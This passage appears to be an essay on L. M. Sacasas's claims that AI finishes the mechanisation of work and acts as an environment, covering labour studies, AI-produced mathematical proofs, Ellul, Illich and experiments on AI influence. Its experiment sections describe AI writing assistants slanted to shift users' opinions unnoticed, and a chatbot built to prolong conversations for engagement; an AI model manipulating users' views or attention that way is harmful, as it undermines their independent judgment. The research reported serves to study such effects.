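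This fits Sacasas's suggestion that AI continues a longstanding trajectory. But it is no evidence that AI caused the slower growth, and about four-fifths of the effect disappears when Gan compares only occupations within the same family. Execution also includes writing computer code, so it is not the same as mechanical work. Gan also reports payroll research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent, relative to others, after late 2022. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work more than to assist it. But he cites other research in which the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrinks sharply when remote work is included in the comparison.

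Some of the most machine-like jobs are hardly exposed to language models. On a widely used scale of whether these models could speed up an occupation's tasks, meat packers and dishwashers score 0 and mathematicians score 1, according to *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026). The scale leaves out robots, and Sacasas was writing mainly about paperwork and services, but his thesis still gives little reason to expect mathematicians at the top.

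### The mathematical results of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models, an event the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is roughly that a certain problem of satisfying many constraints at once is extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable (*As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, told him that this one introduces "a completely new bizarre code".

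Two more famous results followed in November. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the VP versus VNP question, which researchers had been trying to settle since the late 1970s, as a central algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem.

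The models did this work even though no institution had first turned it into box-checking. If mathematicians had known a routine for proving the Unique Games Conjecture, they would have used it. Sacasas said in a footnote that his description did not fit everything called AI, so the proofs do not refute what he wrote in 2023. But they rule out a stronger reading, that work is safe from AI as long as people have kept it creative and difficult.

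A better explanation may be that a program such as Lean can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, so a model can try many approaches and learn which succeed without a person judging every attempt. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) ranks US occupations by features such as whether their tasks have verifiable results and whether a computer can simulate the setting. Gas plant operators and railroad conductors rank high, although they score low on ordinary measures of AI exposure. Chief executives and musicians score high on those measures but rank low here, partly because success in their work can be subjective.

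Checkability would also explain many of Sacasas's cases. A company can check a customer-service call against its script, and a city office can check whether it closed a file within fourteen days. Making work mechanical usually makes it checkable, which is why his pattern often holds. Mathematics, however, was checkable without being mechanical. Proof had explicit standards long before computers, and mathematicians did not adopt them for the sake of efficiency.

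Sacasas's argument about ends explains more of what happened in mathematics than his argument about mechanical work does. On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026). They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that AI companies were turning the tool against its purpose by treating solved problems as a benchmark. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) explains that a solution becomes a real contribution only when other people have absorbed it, and that AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. When Aaronson wrote about the October results, it appeared that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

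Mathematicians had long treated a solved problem as a sign of insight, which was reasonable while only people with insight could solve one. The models solved problems without it, much as the AI system in the allowance office raised the rate of decisions without deciding more claims on their merits.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has changed before, with symbolic calculation and then with computer-assisted proofs. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He may be right about the proofs, since people have only begun to study them. But he agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding,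 so a community that still has to interpret a result does not yet have what it wanted from it.

Events also happened in the reverse of the order Sacasas describes, since the models solved the problems before people began to adapt. In September, when rumours spread that OpenAI had a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, friends of Dor Minzer, a leading expert on it at MIT, warned him to publish whatever he had. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own. Few of those involved seem to have learned to want their own obsolescence, and the medallists' declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

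### Relief from drudgery

Supporters of automation can accept nearly everything Sacasas says about scripted work and still conclude that if a job no longer involves any initiative or judgment, a machine should do it and the person should do something better. Sacasas partly agrees, since he is willing to give machines the work that has already been shaped to suit them. But he objects that AI will free people only from burdens that earlier machines and institutions imposed on them, and that enthusiasts rarely explain what the freedom is for.

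AI may not be aimed at drudgery. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Yu (2026) compared two measures of AI exposure with 21 ratings of working conditions in 754 US occupations, such as hazards, outdoor work, repetition and workers' freedom to set their own tasks. Occupations more exposed to AI involved less dull, dirty and dangerous work. After she adjusted for physical demands, training and wages, the difference shrank considerably, and on the measure designed for language models it was no longer clearly different from zero.

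Yu's results are also a problem for Sacasas, whose thesis suggests that occupations giving workers little discretion should be more exposed to language models. Before those adjustments, these occupations tended to be less exposed. Averages across all occupations may hide the pattern he expects, because they compare farm and factory work with office work, and work in a scripted call centre could still be highly exposed. Exposure also measures what the technology could do, and Yu warns against inferring from such a score that workers will get relief or that they want it.

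Ellul answered the promise of relief with the idea of technical anesthesia. In his example, an efficiency expert turns a worker's movements into reflexes to save energy. A psychologist objects to this subjection and tries to free the worker with a programme based on the laws of fatigue and behaviour, but the programme ends up covering the worker's whole life. Ellul admits that life becomes easier, provided the worker follows the rules exactly. He compares the worker to a patient who takes a narcotic for pain and remains addicted after the cure.

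The comparison does not fit every case. A clerk who no longer types the same letter forty times a day has lost nothing she would want back, and if she goes home an hour earlier, she gains an hour of free time. Whether she does depends on her employer and her bargaining power, which Ellul mostly leaves out. If the company gives her forty more files instead, the machine has sped up her work without reducing it.

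Some dull work also teaches people their trade. Gan suggests that junior workers learn to judge a report or a calculation by producing many of them and making mistakes. If AI takes over first drafts, a shortage of competent senior people might appear only years later, when those juniors would have been ready for promotion. He says this prediction is untested.

Automation can even preserve pointless work. When a person has to spend two days on a report that nobody reads, somebody will eventually ask why the office needs it. If one model writes the report and another summarizes it, the report takes people almost no time, so there is almost no pressure to abolish it.

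## Why Sacasas says AI is an environment and not a tool

In "Render Unto the Machine", Sacasas assumes that people can hand some work to AI and keep the rest for themselves. His essay *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, published on 22 June 2026, makes this look much harder. In it, he attacks the assurance that AI is just a tool and that all will be well if people use it wisely.

Sacasas argues that AI, like smartphones and social media, surrounds people and changes them from the inside, while they believe that being careful keeps them safe. People who recommend wise use treat AI as something outside the user, like a hammer that a carpenter can pick up and put down and stay much the same person, so they think only the use needs watching. Sacasas thinks this view has been refuted by nearly twenty years of smartphones and social media, which shaped even "the most vigilant and virtuous user". He concludes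 that being careful is beside the point, and that trusting in it probably makes matters worse.

AI might surround people whether or not they use it, and it might also change the people who do. Sacasas gave good evidence that it surrounds them in *Do Not Resign From Life*, an essay from earlier in 2026. He cites a *New Yorker* writer whose sixth-grade daughter's school laptop offers to help her write whenever she begins an essay. The offers come back after she dismisses them. But his case against wise use depends on AI changing its users, and a girl who keeps dismissing the offers may be a counterexample. The record of smartphones does not settle the matter either, because what he calls a society-wide experiment had no comparison group.

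Sacasas takes much of the theory from McLuhan, who compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar brings to distract a watchdog. On this view, someone who checks every sentence a chatbot writes is watching the wrong thing, because the medium is meanwhile altering "patterns of perception". McLuhan said that these effects do not occur at the level of opinions or concepts. He also said that a medium's content matters about as much as the stencilling on an atomic bomb. That cannot be right about chatbots, because the same medium can persuade a frightened woman to see a doctor or talk her out of it.

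### The pope's encyclical on AI

Sacasas otherwise admires *Magnifica humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical (a formal teaching letter) on AI, but thinks it makes the same mistake about tools. He relies on an essay by his friend Antón Barba-Kay. Leo says technology is not neutral, because it acquires "the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it". Barba-Kay replies that this is just what people mean when they call technology neutral, that it can serve good or ill and people must choose well. The encyclical also calls AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance. To Barba-Kay, this is like calling cocaine a valuable drug that people should take with a pinch of salt. He thinks the word "tool" suggests a few definite uses, whereas AI has as many uses as language. He adds that AI, like a drug, changes the conditions in which people choose.

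Barba-Kay is only partly right about the pope's sentence. People who call a gun neutral usually mean that its moral character comes from whoever fires it, but Leo also names the people who devise, finance and regulate a technology, and they can give it a character that the user cannot remove. If investors reward a company for the hours people spend with its chatbot, and its engineers design the chatbot accordingly, it will tend to prolong conversations even when the user means well. The pope's wording covers that case but not effects that nobody intended, as when a well-meant chatbot weakens its users' writing simply because it writes well. Sacasas cares most about these unintended effects, and Barba-Kay's complaint is right about them.

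Mathias Risse of Harvard University reads the encyclical as a stronger document. He finds in it Shoshana Zuboff's diagnosis of companies that profit from data about people's behaviour. On this reading, the trouble is a whole system that subordinates people's experience and judgment to extracting data, more than bad actors who misuse technology. Leo describes this as reducing persons to "data, a cog in a machine or a commodity". This puts the encyclical closer to Ellul than Barba-Kay's reading does. But a company could treat people as data without altering how they think, so Risse's reading does not answer the comparison with drugs.

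According to Summarised Essays' *Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?* (2026), Barba-Kay also argues that industrial capitalism compelled people from outside, with factories and time clocks, while digital technology works on their desires from within. Ellul would probably have rejected such a sharp contrast, because the assembly-line workers he described came for the wage and ended up afraid of any change.

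### From Ellul's milieu to Illich's systems

Sacasas takes the difference between a tool and an environment from Illich's late work. Illich came to think his earlier writing on tools was inadequate because people had passed from an age of tools to an age of systems some time in the mid-twentieth century. As far as Sacasas knows, Illich never developed this idea at length. Sacasas himself explains the difference by saying that a person can stand over a tool but cannot stand outside a system.

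The link to Ellul is a 1993 talk that Illich gave in Ellul's honour, which Sacasas first discussed on The Frailest Thing. Illich recalled that Wilkinson, Ellul's translator, had given him *The Technological Society* in Santa Barbara in 1965. Illich adopted Ellul's concept of technique because it let him identify a threshold in education, transport and medicine. Beyond it, he said, such enterprises "absorb, conceptually and physically, the client into the tool", and technique turns people into numbers.

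A woman who checks her blood pressure at home, for example, is using a tool. But her insurer might then set her premium by the readings, her clinic might use them to decide when to see her, and she might stop saying how she feels until she has looked at the display. She would then be part of the arrangement, physically in her routines and conceptually in how she understands her body.

Illich's version has a threshold, so some uses must fall below it. People can therefore ask whether a particular school or clinic has crossed the threshold, and perhaps how it might go back. In 2026 Sacasas drops the threshold and says simply that AI is an environment. This claim is more forceful but gives his readers less to investigate.

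Ellul used the word "milieu" more broadly. In his paper for the Santa Barbara conference of 1962, he wrote that technique had replaced nature as the milieu in which people have to live. A farmer once had to reckon with frost and poor soil, and a city-dweller now has to reckon with timetables, forms and the electricity supply. All techniques together make up this milieu, so nobody can leave it by switching off one machine. Sacasas applies the idea to a single family of technologies and, following Illich and McLuhan, treats it mainly as a matter of perception. Illich said in the same talk that when a society has become a system, the instruments people designed to extend their senses make those senses useless.

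If chatbots did not change their users' perception, Sacasas's argument would fail, but Ellul's would still hold because employers and public offices could oblige people to live with chatbots anyway.

### What the experiments measured

Sacasas acknowledges that his own evidence consists of two anecdotes. A reader at a company of 600,000 people told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. A computer scientist told him that he could feel shifts in his own judgment and plainly see the harm to junior colleagues. But the careful teams may simply be cautious ones that would have chosen the safe option without AI.

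For firmer evidence, Sacasas turns to Charley Johnson's *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*, a reply to Steven Johnson, a writer and co-founder of Google's NotebookLM. Steven Johnson gives a model his draft and asks what he is missing. He thinks this use of AI gives people more to think about instead of thinking for them. Charley Johnson uses two studies to argue that even this careful habit offers little protection.

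Sterling Williams-Ceci, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published one of them in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people, according to the abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants wrote about social issues with an AI assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side, and a survey afterwards found that their attitudes had shifted towards that side. The topics included the death penalty and voting by felons, and the shift was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Attitudes shifted even among people who had accepted none of the suggestions. Participants whose opinions had shifted were no more likely than the others to say that the assistant had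 influenced them.

An earlier experiment found a similar effect. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant that argued for one answer, and this affected both what they wrote and what they said they believed afterwards.

These results are good evidence against the idea that a writer is safe as long as she turns down bad suggestions. The content of the suggestions must have mattered too, because people moved towards whichever side the researchers had chosen, so Charley Johnson goes too far in concluding that the effect comes from the medium and not the information. The researchers also measured opinions, where McLuhan said the effects of technology do not occur. Their results support the pope at least as well as Sacasas,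 because they slanted the assistant on purpose and it took on the character its designers gave it. Outside testing for slant would be a sensible remedy.

In the other study, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from a test on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. Charley Johnson adds that when people consulted it and it was wrong, 73 per cent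 followed it. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when they made mistakes.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their figures also suggest why people might do it. Accuracy rises 25 points when the chatbot is right and falls 15 points when it is wrong. If those effects stay the same however often the chatbot is right, having one improves a person's accuracy on average as long as it is right more than 37.5 per cent of the time. Chatbots that accurate on puzzles are easy to find. Sacasas could answer that correct answers don't prove people can still judge for themselves, but testing that would require taking the chatbot away and seeing how they did.

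In these experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking or scored higher on reasoning surrendered less. When Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and gave them feedback on each one in the third experiment, more of them overrode the chatbot's mistakes, although a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy overall. Vigilance seems to protect people only partly, and some more than others, which is a weaker conclusion than Sacasas draws.

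*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes another experiment, which comes closer to testing perception. In each of 300 trials, participants judged whether an array of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. They switched in only about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, but working with it still made their own judgments more biased. This supports Sacasas better than the puzzles do, though the experiment tested only one narrow judgment and an AI with a consistent bias.

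One recent result, however, suggests that the conditions of use matter. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on an AI when its framing included values. But relying on it less may not be enough to avoid its influence, since people's views shifted in the autocomplete experiments even when they accepted no suggestions.

None of these experiments followed people for years, as an ideal test of Sacasas's thesis would. Shaw and Nave cite the closest evidence, research on endoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors who had repeatedly deferred to an AI's recommendations became worse at diagnosis without it. So the AI affected these doctors' work even when they weren't using it.

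### An asceticism of perception

As a remedy, Sacasas proposes training perception "in an ascetical mode". He contrasts this with media literacy that teaches people correct facts and concepts about media. Asceticism usually means a discipline such as fasting, which changes what a person wants and notices as well as what she does. It also differs from a rule for wise use such as "write your own draft first", which governs a single act and assumes that the person following it can still tell a good draft from a bad one. An ascetic discipline is supposed to preserve that ability.

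The autocomplete experiments partly support Sacasas here. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that neither warning people beforehand nor debriefing them afterwards reduced the shift. A warning is only a little media literacy, and a term's course might do better. But knowing what one thinks of AI also seems to be little help in judging it. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* found no systematic correlation between people's attitudes to AI and their ability to recognise its writing. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* found that how biased people thought a fact-checking system was correlated more strongly with their general trust in AI (0.26) than with the system's accuracy (0.11).

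In the 1993 talk, Illich called for a "disciplined recovery" of the senses and a readiness to obey experience. He considered this necessary for renouncing the technique that hinders friendship. Sacasas quotes Illich's sentence in the blog post and again in 2026, but the second time he omits a phrase about the "chaste look" that the Rule of St Benedict opposes to the lust of the eyes. The omission makes the proposal easier for secular readers to accept, but also removes the passage's only concrete model. Benedict's Rule gave monks fixed hours, limits on food, and companions who kept the same discipline. Illich thought a modern asceticism would have to be profoundly different from any earlier one, and Sacasas calls the project unfinished.

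In *Do Not Resign From Life*, Sacasas tells readers to keep writing, judging and seeking knowledge because these activities bring joy, whether or not a machine can do them as well, just as a swallow-tailed kite keeps flying even though aeroplanes go faster. He also notes that these activities often bring people together.

He does not explain how trained perception would lead to friendship, beyond saying that digital media have damaged social life as well as knowledge. One possible explanation is that friends can see changes in a person that she cannot see in herself. The people whose opinions shifted in the autocomplete experiments did not notice the change. A friend who had argued with one of them about the death penalty for years might have noticed, unless the friend had been writing with the same assistant.

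### Objections from readers

A longtime reader of The Convivial Society commented that Sacasas's rhetoric undermines his remedy. If AI malforms even vigilant and virtuous people, training them seems futile. If training does work, knowing what to refuse and when looks very much like learning to use AI wisely.

Sacasas does not address this directly, but one of his footnotes suggests a reply. He cites Pascal's criticism of the Stoics for supposing that people can always do what they can do once. Sacasas says that using AI requires constant vigilance and that its design wears that vigilance down. So he could say that training should make constant vigilance unnecessary, just as someone who keeps no alcohol at home needs less willpower in the evening. This answers the charge of futility if he stops saying that AI malforms everyone. The reader's other point still holds, because deciding to keep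 AI out of part of one's life is a decision about its use, and it may be a wise one.

Another reader objected that "AI" is an umbrella term, and that a small program that runs on one computer and does one job may be a good tool, unlike a flattering chatbot. Sacasas had already agreed with the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Do Not Resign From Life*, that AI is not one thing and does not act, so his thesis is best read as a claim about chatbots and the media around them. But narrow systems can also do harm. The endoscopy research found that doctors' unaided skill suffered after they used AI for a specific medical task.

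A third reader agreed with Sacasas but plans to keep calling AI a tool, because companies want people to think of it as a friend or a conscious mind, and the word "tool" discourages that. The worry is reasonable, since Shaw and Nave, who reject "tool" as too weak, end up calling AI "a co-agent in reasoning". Sacasas could reply that people don't mistake an environment, such as a building, for a companion either. But people often treat their surroundings, unlike their tools, as if nobody had made them.

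The same reader pointed out that a violin also forms the person who plays it by training her fingers and her ear. A violinist can put the instrument down and still hear music differently because of it. So a thing can change its user even if she can put it down, and the change is not necessarily harmful. Sacasas needs a way to distinguish the violin from the chatbot, which the contrast between tools and environments does not provide.
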